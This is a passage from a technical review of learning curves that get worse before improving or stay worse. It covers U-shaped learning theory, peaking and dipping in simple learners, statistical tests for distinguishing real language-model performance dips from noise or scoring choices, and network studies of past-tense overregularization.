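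The trap resembles the conflict between a rule and its exceptions when children learn verbs, but the order is different. This learner generalises first and later falls back on a list of individual cases, while a child starts with the list. Carlucci and Case warn against drawing firm conclusions about people from the trap.

A middle version, vacillatory learning, lets the learner end up switching among a limited number of correct grammars. Allowing two grammars makes more collections learnable than allowing one, and each increase in the limit adds more. Forbidding U-shapes removes all of these gains, because any learner that switches among a few correct grammars without making a U-shape can be converted into one that settles on a single correct grammar. The second learner copies each of the first one's conjectures when it is new and ignores the repeats. Once the first learner reaches a correct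 grammar, all its later outputs are correct, and only finitely many of them are new. The second learner therefore settles on the last new grammar, which is correct.

The known collections that require U-shapes are artificial. In one, each language describes itself through one or both of its two smallest numbers, which encode a grammar for the whole language; none of its other numbers do. Carlucci and Case expect some readers to object to such examples. They reply that logicians first used similarly self-referential statements to prove that arithmetic has unprovable truths, and took more than forty years to find natural examples. This is only an analogy, and they list finding a natural collection that requires U-shapes as a challenge for future research.

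### Learners with little memory

The learners described so far can consult everything they have seen. Limiting their memory can change whether they need U-shapes. An iterative learner has access only to its latest conjecture and the current sentence. Case and Moelius (2008) proved in *U-shaped, iterative, and iterative-with-counter learning* that such learners never need U-shapes. Other learners cannot consult even their last conjecture and have only a fixed number of memory states. U-shapes don't help such a learner if it has two states, or one bit of memory. With three states, a learner that uses U-shapes can master some collections that no learner with a fixed number of states could master without them, however large that number. Learners with no preset limit on the number of states don't need U-shapes.

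Some learners have no memory of their own but can ask whether a particular sentence has appeared before. With one question per step, they can learn some collections only by going through U-shapes, and they still need U-shapes when allowed any larger fixed number of questions. Carlucci and Case conjecture that learners able to remember a few past sentences, which would be more like people, also need U-shapes, but they had no proof. These results do not support a general rule that learners with better memories have less need to regress.

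The theorems establish that, for some collections of languages, every successful learner gets worse on some text along the way. Because they assume eventual success, they can't be used to show that a particular dip will end. A program that finds the right grammar, drops it and never returns to it has failed to learn the language, and the theorems do not cover it. Gold's model also has no deadline and counts each conjecture as wholly right or wrong, so forecasters can't use it to predict how deep or long a dip will be. Still, a decline need not mean a training method is faulty, since on some tasks every method that works will produce one.

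### Error that peaks and falls again

Statistical learning theory replaces the worst possible text with random samples. A program $A$ trains on a set $S_n$ of $n$ examples drawn independently from a fixed source, and $R$ is the resulting model's error on new examples from that source. The learning curve plots the average over all the training sets that the program might have drawn:

$$\bar R_n=\mathbb{E}_{S_n}\big[R(A(S_n))\big]$$

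Any single training set can be unrepresentative, so a rise in error in one run may mean little. *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (Loog and Viering, 2022) collects cases in which even the error averaged over training sets rises as the sets grow.

One such pattern is peaking, a temporary rise in error as data grow, followed by recovery. The standard example is a program that predicts a quantity from a weighted sum of $d$ measurements. It chooses the weights by least squares, which means that it minimises the squared gaps between its predictions and the correct answers. If several sets of weights fit the examples perfectly, it takes the one with the smallest weights. Suppose that the measurements are independent standard normal variables, the squares of the true weights add up to $s$, and the answers contain random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The expected squared error on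 new examples, beyond the unavoidable noise, is then

$$E(n)=s\left(1-\frac{n}{d}\right)+\frac{\sigma^2 n}{d-n-1}\quad (n<d-1),\qquad E(n)=\frac{\sigma^2 d}{n-d-1}\quad (n>d+1)$$

| Training examples | 0 | 50 | 90 | 110 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra error | 4.0 | 3.0 | 10.4 | 11.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

*Calculated for 100 measurements, with s = 4 and σ² = 1.*

The term with $s$ is the part of the true pattern that the program has not yet captured, and it shrinks steadily. The terms with $\sigma^2$ come from noise that the program has mistaken for pattern. Near 100 examples, the program has just enough weights to fit every example exactly, including the noise, which can require very large weights. With far fewer examples, many sets of weights fit exactly, and the program can choose one whose weights are small. With far more examples, it can't fit the noise exactly and averages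 it out instead.

The same peak can appear when the training set stays fixed and the model grows. In this pattern, called double descent, error falls, rises to a peak where the model can only just fit its training data, and then falls again. Researchers have also seen it in deep neural networks, and *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) lists versions that occur as data, model size or training time increases. For simple linear models, theory predicts where the peak will be, so a forecaster can check whether a rise in error occurs there. More complicated models can have several peaks. Double descent concerns a model's error on data like its training data, so it does not directly explain dips on tasks such as Memo Trap.

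Peaking depends on tuning as well as data. Regularization penalizes large weights, which prevents the program from using extreme weights to fit noise. When the measurements are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the best penalty removes the peak, but a badly chosen one may not. In *Making Learners (More) Monotone*, Viering, Mey and Loog (2019) set the penalty using held-out data and compared the results with ordinary least squares. With the penalty, the average error curve no longer rose on artificial data designed to cause peaking or on images of handwritten digits. Error averaged over the whole curve fell from 0.198 to 0.147 on the artificial data and from 0.42 to 0.35 on the digits.

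Individual runs remained uneven, however. On the artificial data, error rose at 43% of the steps within a run with the tuned penalty and at 31% without it. Anyone who sees only one run, as is usual with large language models, could see many small declines in performance even though the average curve has none.

Loss can also rise temporarily because a learner started out right by luck. Loog and Viering describe a program that estimates how often a fair coin lands heads. Before any flips, it treats all biases as equally likely and so gives heads a probability of 1/2, which happens to be correct. The first flip gives the program more information about the coin, but it moves the estimate to 1/3 or 2/3 and raises the average log loss from 0.69 to 0.75. The loss returns to 0.69 only after many more flips.

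### Error that rises and stays up

In 2012 Marco Loog and Robert Duin described what they called the dipping phenomenon, in which error reaches a minimum at some finite amount of data, then rises and never returns to that minimum, even with unlimited data. This occurs only if the model is too restricted to express the correct rule and training minimises something other than the error used to judge the model. The second condition is common because the number of wrong answers is hard to minimise directly, so programs minimise a substitute loss instead.

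A small invented case meets both conditions. A program must sort items into classes A and B using one number, $x$. Half of all items are in B and have $x=0$. Another 40% are in A with $x=1$, and the last 10% are in A with $x=-20$. The program gives A items a target of +1 and B items −1, fits a straight line to these targets by least squares, and predicts A wherever the line is above zero. A line crosses zero at most once, so it can't classify all three groups correctly. The best rule it can produce predicts A above $x=\tfrac12$ and misclassifies only the 10% at $x=-20$.

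Now train the program on $k$ items from each class. If all the A items come from $x=1$, the line slopes upwards and the error is 10%. For $k$ up to 20, even one item from $x=-20$ tips the line the other way. The program then gets the distant group right but puts every item at $x=1$ in B, for an error of 40%. The chance that all $k$ of the A items come from $x=1$ is $0.8^k$, so the expected error is

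$$0.1\cdot 0.8^k+0.4\,(1-0.8^k)=0.4-0.3\cdot 0.8^k$$

| Items per class | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected error (%) | 16.0 | 20.8 | 30.2 | 36.8 | 39.7 | 40.0 |

Guessing without data would give an error of 50%. The program's error falls to 16% with its first pair of examples, then rises and settles at 40%. The error rises because, in larger samples, the line tips whenever more than one in 21 A items comes from $x=-20$, and the true share is one in five.

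The error rises because the program minimizes a substitute loss rather than the error itself. With unlimited data, the fitted line has an average squared loss of 0.93, while every line that follows the best rule has a loss above 1. More data therefore help the program find a line that classifies poorly. Regularization doesn't help, because a penalty on the slope flattens the line without moving the point where it crosses zero. It also failed in Viering and colleagues' experiment, where the tuned penalty left the average error at 0.49 on data designed to produce dipping. The mismatch can do far more damage than in this example. Loog and Viering cite a construction by Shai Ben-David and colleagues in which a family of standard linear classifiers approaches an error of 100% as data grow.

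A more flexible model solves the problem. The curve $0.1x^2+1.9x-1$ equals −1 at $x=0$ and +1 at both $x=1$ and $x=-20$, so it classifies every item correctly, and least squares finds it once the sample includes all three groups. A dip can therefore persist as data is added but disappear when the model becomes more flexible. *The Shape of Learning Curves* gives the general result. If the model can express the true rule and the substitute loss is of a suitable kind, minimising that loss also minimises the error in the long run, which rules out the dipping phenomenon.

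Loog, Viering and Mey (2019) found in *Minimizers of the Empirical Risk and Risk Monotonicity* that error can rise even when a learner minimises the same loss by which it is judged. Such a rise eventually passes with squared loss, but with absolute loss, which measures the gap between the prediction and the true value without squaring it, one known curve goes up and down forever.

Another remedy is to keep the old model. Viering and colleagues wrote a program that tests each newly trained model against the best earlier one on fresh data and switches only if the new one is significantly better. On the dipping data, this lowered the average error from 0.49 to 0.38. Theorists have since proved that every class of classification rules that is learnable in the standard statistical sense has a learner whose expected error never rises. Gold's learners cannot use a test like Viering's, because correct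 sentences alone can never show that a conjecture is too large.

Language models clearly meet one condition for the dipping phenomenon, since they are trained to lower their loss on text but tested on their answers. It is less clear that a richer model would end the resulting dips, because the guarantee applies when test items come from the same source as the training data, and those in tasks such as Memo Trap do not. These dips are closer to negative transfer, in which more data from one source makes a learner worse on another. *The Shape of Learning Curves* treats negative transfer as a form of dipping. A larger model may fit the first source better without improving on the second, so the theory does not guarantee that scale will reverse such dips, though it does not rule this out.

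### How often ordinary learners get worse

Many practitioners have dismissed these patterns as curiosities of artificial problems. To test this view, *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) trained standard classification programs on 265 tabular datasets. The study started with 16 training examples, tested about eight training sizes per doubling, and repeated each measurement 25 times with different splits of the data.

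To test whether a curve is non-monotone, meaning that error rises somewhere, they find the two sizes with the largest rise in error between them and apply a paired t-test to the 25 repeats. Picking the largest of many differences makes a chance finding likely, so they divide the usual 5% threshold by the number of pairs. A curve with 50 sizes has 1,225 pairs, so the p-value for its largest rise must be below about 0.00004.

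| Preparation of the data | Non-monotone | Peaking | Dipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9 | 5.0 | 6.1 |
| Columns rescaled to a fixed range | 11.2 | 3.3 | 8.5 |
| Columns rescaled to equal spread | 9.2 | 2.9 | 6.3 |

*Per cent of curves on the 72 most carefully selected datasets, from Yan and colleagues.*

"Dipping" here means only that error at the largest size is significantly higher than at some smaller one. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that these dips have been shown to last only within the range tested. They also warn that up to 5% of curves could be false positives, which would be enough to account for the peaking figures. Better evidence that some peaks are real comes from linear discriminant analysis, a close relative of the least-squares classifier. Its error peaks when the number of examples is about equal to the number of columns, as theory predicts. Peaks in a simple neural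 network came instead from the way the software splits examples into small batches for training. At certain sizes the last batch contained only one or a few examples, which Yan and colleagues found was enough to spoil the fit.

These figures are a weak base rate for language models, partly because they depend heavily on which programs are in the collection. The share of curves with any irregularity, counting sudden improvements as well as declines, ranged from 1.5% for CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, to 74.3% for TabNet, a neural network whose default settings probably don't suit small datasets. Yan and colleagues used default settings throughout and have not tested whether tuning would remove the declines. Each program was also tested on the same task it was trained on, whereas a language model is trained on general text and then tested on tasks that testers choose, sometimes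 because they expect larger models to fail.

Someone who has already seen a dip needs to know what share of dips recover. The table doesn't show this, even for these programs. Unrecovered declines outnumber peaks in all three rows, but a curve must pass three statistical tests to count as peaking and only one to count as dipping, and some of the declines might have reversed with more data.

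## How to tell a real dip from noise or a choice of measure

A larger model can score lower than a smaller one even if it is no worse at the task. The test may suit the smaller model by chance, or the larger one may have come from an unlucky training run. Researchers can also create a dip by accident through which questions they keep or how they score the answers. A forecaster should rule out these explanations before asking whether a dip will pass.

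### Too few questions

Suppose a small model scores 60% and a larger one 55%. A test contains only some of the questions it could have asked, so each score has a standard error, which measures how far it typically lies from the model's score over all such questions. If two models with scores $p_1$ and $p_2$ each answer $n$ independent questions, the difference in standard errors is

$$z=\frac{p_1-p_2}{\sqrt{\dfrac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}+\dfrac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}}$$

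When the models are equally good, $z$ falls outside ±1.96 only 5% of the time. With 300 questions per model, the five-point fall gives a $z$ of about 1.2, which could easily arise by chance. With 1,000 questions per model, $z$ is about 2.3.

This formula treats the two sets of answers as unrelated, but models usually answer the same questions and find many of the same ones hard. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a paired test, which compares the models question by question. Let $b$ be the number of questions that only the small model gets right and $c$ the number that only the large one does. Then

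$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2/n}}$$

On 300 shared questions, a five-point fall means that $b-c=15$, where $b$ is the number of questions only the earlier model got right and $c$ is the number only the later model got right. If the two models' answers were unrelated, $b$ and $c$ would be about 81 and 66, and $z$ would again be 1.2. If the models agree more often, so that $b$ is 30 and $c$ is 15, $z$ is 2.3. Pairing then raises $z$ as much as adding 700 questions per model would.

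Miller calculates that even with pairing, a test needs about 1,000 questions to detect a three-point difference 80% of the time, under plausible assumptions. The questions must also be independent. DROP, a reading test, has many questions about each passage, and the standard error tripled when Miller accounted for this. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the standard errors reported in typical evaluations are 40–60% too small.

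### One training run per size

Testing a network on more questions measures that network more precisely, but it doesn't show whether another network of the same size would do as well. Training starts from random parameter values and takes the data in random order, both set by a number called the seed. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed. The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point spread was larger than every effect of data or training method they had been trying to interpret, while the sampling error was only ±3.4 points.

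To detect a true difference $\Delta$ nine times out of ten, when scores vary between runs with standard deviation $\sigma$, a researcher needs about

$$2\left(\frac{(1.96+1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

runs of each model. With the Greek model's $\sigma$ of 4.4 points, a five-point dip would take 17 runs per size. Three runs give only a rough estimate of $\sigma$, though, and other training methods may be steadier.

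Small models trained from scratch seem to be steadier on average. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) studied ten runs of each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was similar across seeds, except in two runs at the largest size whose loss had spiked during training. Partway through training, the median accuracy of the ten runs fell at every size except the largest, so one unlucky run can't explain the dip.

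The same runs agreed much less on individual questions, scoring about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. So when a new release fails questions its predecessor answered correctly, the two models may differ no more than two runs with different seeds do.

Few developers can afford to train a large model ten times. A cheaper way to estimate noise is to compare scores across checkpoints, the snapshots saved during training. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 1-billion-parameter model's score on ARC Challenge, a science test, varied over a range of 1.7 points during its last 30 checkpoints. Tests whose scores varied more between checkpoints also tended to vary more between runs with different random seeds. Averaging the last few checkpoints removes some of this noise, but it can't reveal that a whole run went badly.

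An average across training runs can be misleading when some runs succeed and others fail. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) trained small models to count through sequences of up to 30 numbers, then tested them on sequences of 60. With 250 seeds at each size, average accuracy fell and then rose as the networks got wider. The successful runs kept improving, but the average dipped because fewer runs succeeded at the middle widths. A forecaster in this situation has to predict both how likely a run is to succeed and how well a successful model will perform.

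Single runs can produce a dip even when the success rate does not change with size. If half of all runs succeed at every size, a curve with one run at each of three sizes will show success, failure and success one time in eight.

### Testing for a U-shape

Researchers often test for a U-shape by fitting a quadratic curve, $y=a+\beta x+\gamma x^2$, and checking whether $\gamma$ is significantly above zero. A significant $\gamma$ shows that the curve bends upward, but the data may never actually rise. For example, the earlier invented formula $B$, $37.5+22.5\cdot3^{-x}$, keeps falling as model size grows. A quadratic fitted to nine evenly spaced points on it, from $x=0$ to $x=4$, still has a highly significant $\gamma$, and it turns upward at $x\approx3.1$, well inside the data, only because it is a quadratic.

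Lind and Mehlum's stricter test for a U shape, in *With or Without U?* (2010), requires the fitted curve to slope significantly downwards at the low end of the data and significantly upwards at the high end. At the 5% level, this is equivalent to checking that a 90% confidence interval for the turning point lies inside the range of the data. In their example, an inverted U relating national income to inequality, the quadratic term was 2.9 standard errors from zero, but the slope at the high end was only 1.85 standard errors from zero because the turning point was close to the edge of the data.

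Their test still assumes that the true curve is quadratic. On the nine invented points, it finds a slope at the high end that is 3.0 standard errors above zero, and wrongly reports a U. In *Two-lines*, Simonsohn (2017) objects to this assumption and proposes fitting two straight lines, one to the low values of $x$ and one to the high. This test reports a U only if the slopes have opposite signs and each is significant by itself. Both lines slope down wherever the break falls on the invented curve, so the test correctly finds no U.

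Neither test has much power with the four to eight model sizes in a typical family. Fitting two lines takes four parameters, so the noise can't be estimated from only four sizes. With six sizes, each slope must be at least 4.3 standard errors from zero to count as significant, and with eight sizes, at least 2.8. Lind and Mehlum's test can run on four sizes, but both end slopes must then exceed 6.3 standard errors. Failing to find a U in so few points is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

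With the answers to individual questions, a researcher can test the fall and the later rise separately, each as a paired comparison between two models, and require both to be significant. On Memo Trap, PaLM's rise from 31.0% to 40.2% would give a $z$ of 2.4 with only 300 questions, even without pairing. This shows that the largest model did better than the 62-billion-parameter one, but with only one model at each size, researchers can't tell whether a second training run would produce the same upturn.

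### Questions and results chosen after the fact

Suppose a larger and a smaller model each have a 70% chance of answering any question correctly on any attempt. A researcher asks both 1,000 questions and keeps the roughly 300 that the larger model gets wrong. On those questions, the larger model scores 0% and the smaller one about 70%. If the researcher asks the same questions again, both score about 70% and the gap disappears. Real models fail some questions consistently, so usually only part of the gap would disappear.

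*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* singled out 115 problems because small models had beaten large ones on them, so a second test would probably show a smaller gap even with the same prompt. Measuring how much a request for short answers helps therefore requires comparing the results under that request with a fresh run under the old prompt. If the models give the same answer every time, a fresh run would only repeat the old results, so the comparison needs new questions of the same kind.

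Some benchmarks build in this selection by discarding questions that are easy for a panel of models. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, proves that a panel member can't gain from its own vote, since a question is more likely to be kept if that model fails it and removed if it succeeds. The filtering can also hurt models related to panel members. Models descended from Llama 2 cast half the votes for MMLU-Pro, which draws partly on an older test, MMLU. Among the old questions that survived, the models whose order changed most were descendants of Llama 2 and models scoring near chance. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) also found that no model rose in rank when its own base model had done the filtering. If the filter were a family's largest model, that model would look worse relative to the family's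 smaller models than it really is.

Choosing the baseline after seeing the scores has a similar effect. The best of ten checkpoints on a flat but noisy curve is typically about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, so a later score will almost always look like a fall when compared with the best earlier one. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that scores were consistently biased upward when researchers reported the winning setup's score on the same data they had used to pick it.

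Testing many tasks also turns up false dips. If nothing has changed on 20 tasks and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The simplest correction is to divide the significance threshold by the number of tests, as Yan and colleagues did for their learning curves. With 20 tests, $z$ must exceed about 3.0, so the fall from 60% to 55% on 1,000 unpaired questions would no longer count. When Li widened a benchmark to include items its makers had left out, one of 15 pairs of models swapped places. Li had not corrected for the 15 comparisons, and the reversal disappeared after the added items were reweighted to resemble the original ones.

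### Leaked questions and mixed families

Test questions sometimes leak into training text, and larger models generally memorise more of it. Suppose two models would both score 50% on a test if none of its questions had leaked, but a tenth of them have. If the small model has memorised 10% of the leaked answers and the large one 80%, their scores become 50.5% and 54%. Leakage can therefore create a false recovery or hide a real dip. Removing suspect questions only partly solves the problem. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) explains that detectors miss some leaked questions and that the remaining questions may not represent the original test. Questions written after training ended are safer.

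A curve should also include only models from one family, trained on the same data by the same method. Otherwise, a dip may appear where the curve switches from one family to another. Li describes a comparison in which descendants of Llama and Qwen were almost tied, but choosing different questions from the same benchmarks gave either family a lead of 6 to 11 points. Base models, which developers have not yet fine-tuned into assistants, are preferable because fine-tuning can also differ by model size.

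### The same answers scored in different ways

On a multiple-choice question, a language model gives each option a probability, and the tester usually counts the most probable option as its answer. Consider an invented question with two options:

| Measure | Small model | Large model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right option | 0.02 | 0.10 | Better |
| Probability of the wrong option | 0.01 | 0.15 | |
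| Right option's share of the two | 0.67 | 0.40 | Worse |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 | Worse |

*Invented figures. The remaining probability goes to text that is not among the options.*

The large model assigns the right answer five times the probability that the small model does, but it gets the question wrong because the wrong answer's probability rose even more. Accuracy can also hide a decline, since it would stay at 1 if the right option's share of the probability fell from 0.9 to 0.6.

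In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) measured how much each step in calculating a score weakens its correlation with scale. On ARC Challenge, the log probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of questions. This fell to 40% of questions for the right answer's share of the probability among the available options, and lower still for accuracy. The Brier score, which squares the errors in those shares and so varies smoothly, did not restore the correlation, because it still depends on the wrong options.

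A measure that ignores the wrong options is much less noisy. Heineman and colleagues compared the usual scores with bits per byte, which depends only on the probability of the correct answer and its length. Switching to bits per byte raised the ratio of signal (the spread between models) to noise (the variation between checkpoints) from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP, a programming test. But on a task like Memo Trap, bits per byte could improve while the model chose the wrong word more often, so it would not be measuring the skill in question. A researcher should report both measures and treat a disagreement as a clue to how the probabilities of the wrong options are changing.

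Some irregularities remain under a different metric. When Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of loss, their runs still fell into separate groups. But changing the scoring rule can reverse an entire trend, as in a study of models' forecasts discussed later. An average can also change direction because scores on easy and hard questions move opposite ways.

### A claimed trade-off between reasoning and truthfulness

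In *Lying Is Just a Phase*, Amin (2026) claims to have found a general pattern behind dips in truthfulness, based on 63 base models from 16 families. Amin measures reasoning with HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most sensible continuation of a passage, and truthfulness with TruthfulQA, which tests whether it repeats popular misconceptions. Amin argues that in small models truthfulness falls as reasoning improves, but that above a critical size, which depends on the family, both improve together. If this were right, a forecaster could use a family's critical size to predict when its dip in truthfulness should end.

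The main evidence is a correlation of −0.989 between the two scores in the eight Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. This correlation is very unlikely to be due to chance, but any score that rises steadily with model size will correlate strongly with any that falls steadily. The result shows that TruthfulQA scores declined as Pythia models grew, but not that better reasoning caused the decline.

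The correlation also fits poorly with the claimed recovery. Amin puts Pythia's critical size at 3.5 billion parameters, so the two largest models should be on the improving side. Yet with those models included, a straight downward line accounts for 98% of the variation in TruthfulQA, which leaves little for an upturn to explain. The 95% confidence interval for the critical size runs from 2.9 to 13.4 billion, beyond the size of the largest model. This isn't a formal failure of Lind and Mehlum's check, which uses a 90% interval, but it's a strong warning that the data may not contain the turn. Elsewhere the paper treats the 2.8-billion-parameter model as above the critical size, although 2.8 billion is below the entire interval.

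For other families, the critical size ranges from 0.12 billion parameters for OPT to 7 billion for Falcon, and Phi and Qwen3 have none. Amin attributes the differences to architecture and training data. That may be true, but a threshold that can fall anywhere, or below the smallest model, is compatible with almost any curve. Amin says the claim would be weakened by a family of at least five models, spanning 0.1 to 10 billion parameters, with no change of direction. Qwen3 has five models and no change of direction, but Amin counts it as confirmation that carefully chosen data removes the trade-off. Nearly all the OPT models lie above that family's critical size, so their two scores should rise together, but the correlation is −0.428, which is too weak with eight models to establish a trend in either direction.

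Amin locates each threshold by dividing the change in TruthfulQA between neighbouring sizes by the change in HellaSwag and finding where the ratio changes sign. Small amounts of noise can flip that sign. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), three runs of a 1.6-billion-parameter model scored between 34.7 and 35.5 on TruthfulQA, although they differed only in the last tenth of their training. Fully separate runs would probably vary more. Amin says three model sizes are enough for the method, but if TruthfulQA scores were pure noise, the middle size would score lowest a third of the time.

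The paper presents OLMo, a model family from another laboratory, as independent confirmation. OLMo's TruthfulQA score was 31.1% at both 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, while its HellaSwag score rose by 13.9 points, so the ratio of the TruthfulQA change to the HellaSwag change was exactly zero. But Amin used OLMo's own scores to calibrate the boundary, then found that OLMo sat on it. TruthfulQA has only 817 questions, so unless the two models' answers are paired by question, the difference between their scores is uncertain by about 4.5 points either way. The ratio could then be anywhere from −0.3 to 0.3, a much wider range than the −0.1 to 0.1 that Amin classes as the transition.

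Amin also argues that the trade-off arises because narrow networks squeeze both skills through too small an output layer. To allow for this, the paper divides both scores by the network's width, relative to a width of 512, and Pythia's correlation changes from −0.989 to +0.963. An invented family shows why that is no surprise:

| Width | HellaSwag | TruthfulQA | HellaSwag, divided | TruthfulQA, divided |
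|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 30 | 45 | 30.0 | 45.0 |
| 1,024 | 35 | 42 | 17.5 | 21.0 |
| 2,048 | 45 | 39 | 11.3 | 9.8 |
| 4,096 | 60 | 36 | 7.5 | 4.5 |

The original scores have a correlation of −0.98, and the scores divided by width have a correlation of +1.00. Width grows eightfold, so the division makes both columns shrink regardless of how the skills change. Amin acknowledges that dividing by a shared, growing number can create a positive correlation, and relies instead on measurements inside the networks. In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, internal patterns for reasoning and truthfulness prompts became less similar at the output layer, and a wider layer reversed this. This tests the proposed bottleneck more directly, but it covers only the similarity of internal patterns in a single model of that size, which also has fewer layers than the Pythia models closest to it in size.

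The paper's evidence from recent frontier models doesn't supply the missing support, because it correlates a programming test with a science test and includes no measure of truthfulness. That leaves a decline in TruthfulQA scores within several older families, and the Pythia data do not establish the claimed recovery. A stronger test would fix each family's predicted threshold in advance and train several models on both sides of it. The repeated Pythia runs released by van der Wal and colleagues could be used to measure noise in the declining part of the curve, but they stop at 410 million parameters, far below the model size at the claimed turn.

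## What happens inside networks when a skill fades or returns

A forecaster who has ruled out noise and scoring effects knows that a skill declined, but not why. Researchers can look for the cause in small networks, where they control the training data and can examine every connection at any point in training. In some experiments a skill dips and recovers, while in others it fades even though training otherwise goes well.

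### A curve with an exception

*The Dynamics of Quasiregular Neural Learning* (Sabatelli, 2026) models the child's problem with "went" using a single curve. A small network receives a number between 0 and 1 and must output the height of a sine curve at that point, except between 0.55 and 0.70, where the correct output is 0.8 higher. The sine curve stands for the rule of adding "-ed", and the raised stretch stands for the irregular verbs.

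Sabatelli trained 20 networks with different random seeds for 1,200 epochs, or passes through the training data. Exceptions made up about 15% of the 256 examples, and the mix never changed. Any dip therefore had to come from learning itself. Rumelhart and McClelland's 1986 network, by contrast, got worse after its vocabulary suddenly changed.

To see which way the errors went, Sabatelli subtracted the sine curve from the network's output and averaged the result over the middle of the raised stretch:

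$$\Delta_t=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\hat f_t(x)-\sin(2\pi x)\big]$$

An offset of 0 means the network is following the rule, and 0.8 means it has the exceptions right. The offset was about 0.65 early in training, fell to 0.43 and then rose towards 0.8. Error on the rest of the curve fell throughout. The dip was therefore temporary, and the network's outputs moved towards the rule rather than becoming erratic.

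Rarer exceptions produced deeper dips. The offset fell by about 0.5 when exceptions made up 2.5% of the data and hardly at all when they made up 40%. Sabatelli then replaced the sine curve with three other regular patterns, keeping the same raised stretch. Two produced dips, but with the third the offset fell by only 0.005. Sabatelli does not settle why the results differed.

The formulas suggest an answer. In the middle of the raised stretch, the sine curve averages about −0.70, so the correct output averages about 0.10. A network that has learned nothing and outputs zero everywhere is already close to that, with an offset of 0.70.

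| Regular pattern | Offset of a network that outputs zero | Size of the dip |
|---|---|---|
| Sine curve | 0.70 | about 0.22 |
| Sine curve plus a faster wave | 0.89 | clear, no figure given |
| Sine curve plus a bump | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| Cubic curve plus a faster wave | −0.48 | 0.005 |

*First column of figures calculated from Sabatelli's formulas; dips as Sabatelli reports them, with exceptions at 15%.*

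The three patterns that produced dips are the ones on which an untrained network starts out near the right answers. Even a straight line fitted to all the sine data would have an offset of 0.60. The early offset of 0.65 may therefore reflect where the network started more than any learning of the exceptions, much as the smallest PaLM's score on Memo Trap was close to guessing. Lowering the stretch by 0.8 instead of raising it would test this, because the network would then start far from the right answers. The evidence for the recovery is stronger than the evidence for the loss, since the networks did end up with the exceptions nearly right.

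### Networks that learn English verbs

Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, returned to the past tense with a kind of network developed for machine translation. It read each verb one sound at a time and produced the past tense the same way. They trained it on 80% of a list of 4,039 verbs for 100 passes, giving every verb equal weight.

By the end, the network got 97.6% of the irregular verbs in its training list right, but only 28.6% of those in a separate test list. All its errors on unfamiliar irregular verbs were overregularizations, which come from applying the regular rule to an exception, as in "throwed".

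Kirov and Cotterell saw no clear U-shape across the irregular verbs as a group, but individual verbs switched back and forth. The network produced "clinged" after five passes, "clung" after eleven, "clinged" again after fourteen, and settled on "clung" only after several more changes. A researcher who tested one verb at only two points could have reported a decline, a recovery or no change.

That network was trained only to form past tenses, whereas language models learn them while learning to predict text. Haga, Sugawara and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling Overregularization in Children with Small Language Models*, trained small models on about 5 million words that adults had spoken to children. They then checked whether a model gave a higher probability to a sentence with "ate" or to the same sentence with "eated". They counted a verb only after both its basic form and its past tense had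 appeared in training.

For one group of verbs, which includes "bring", "make" and "teach", a model that read text character by character went through the three stages that psychologists describe in children. It mostly chose the correct forms at 1,000 to 2,000 training steps, favoured the wrong ones until about 4,000, and then gradually improved, though its preferences were still unstable at the end. For five of the eight groups, the model never reached this last stage and finished training preferring the wrong form. It did so about 90% of the time for "build", "bend" and "spend".

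Haga and colleagues offer two explanations. The models may have been too small or trained on too little text, in which case larger models or more text should help. Alternatively, the test may have been unfair, because many of its sentences lack a word such as "yesterday" that calls for the past tense. The model might then favour "eated" just because "eat" is a common string of letters, and more training might not change that.

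Larger models trained on ordinary text show little sign of a general dip. In *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested Pythia and other open models on word forms at many points in training. On average, the preference for correct forms stayed flat until shortly before 100 million tokens, rose until somewhere between 1 billion and 10 billion, and then levelled off. However, the 32 test items mostly covered agreement, plurals and pronouns, and none compared forms like "went" and "goed".

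Shirin Abkenar and colleagues also describe a U-shape across model sizes on one item, the continuation of "Smiles indicate". Pythia models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters preferred "happiness", the 6.9-billion model preferred "happy", and the 12-billion model preferred "happiness" again. They suggest that the 6.9-billion model had learned how often "smiles" and "happy" occur together, and that the largest had reconciled this with the grammar, but they did not test that explanation. With a single item and one training run per size, this pattern could easily arise by chance.

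### A skill that training stops needing

In-context learning means using examples in the prompt to do a task without changing the model's weights. In-weights learning means answering from information stored in the weights during training. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023), Singh, Chan and colleagues built a task that a model could solve either way.

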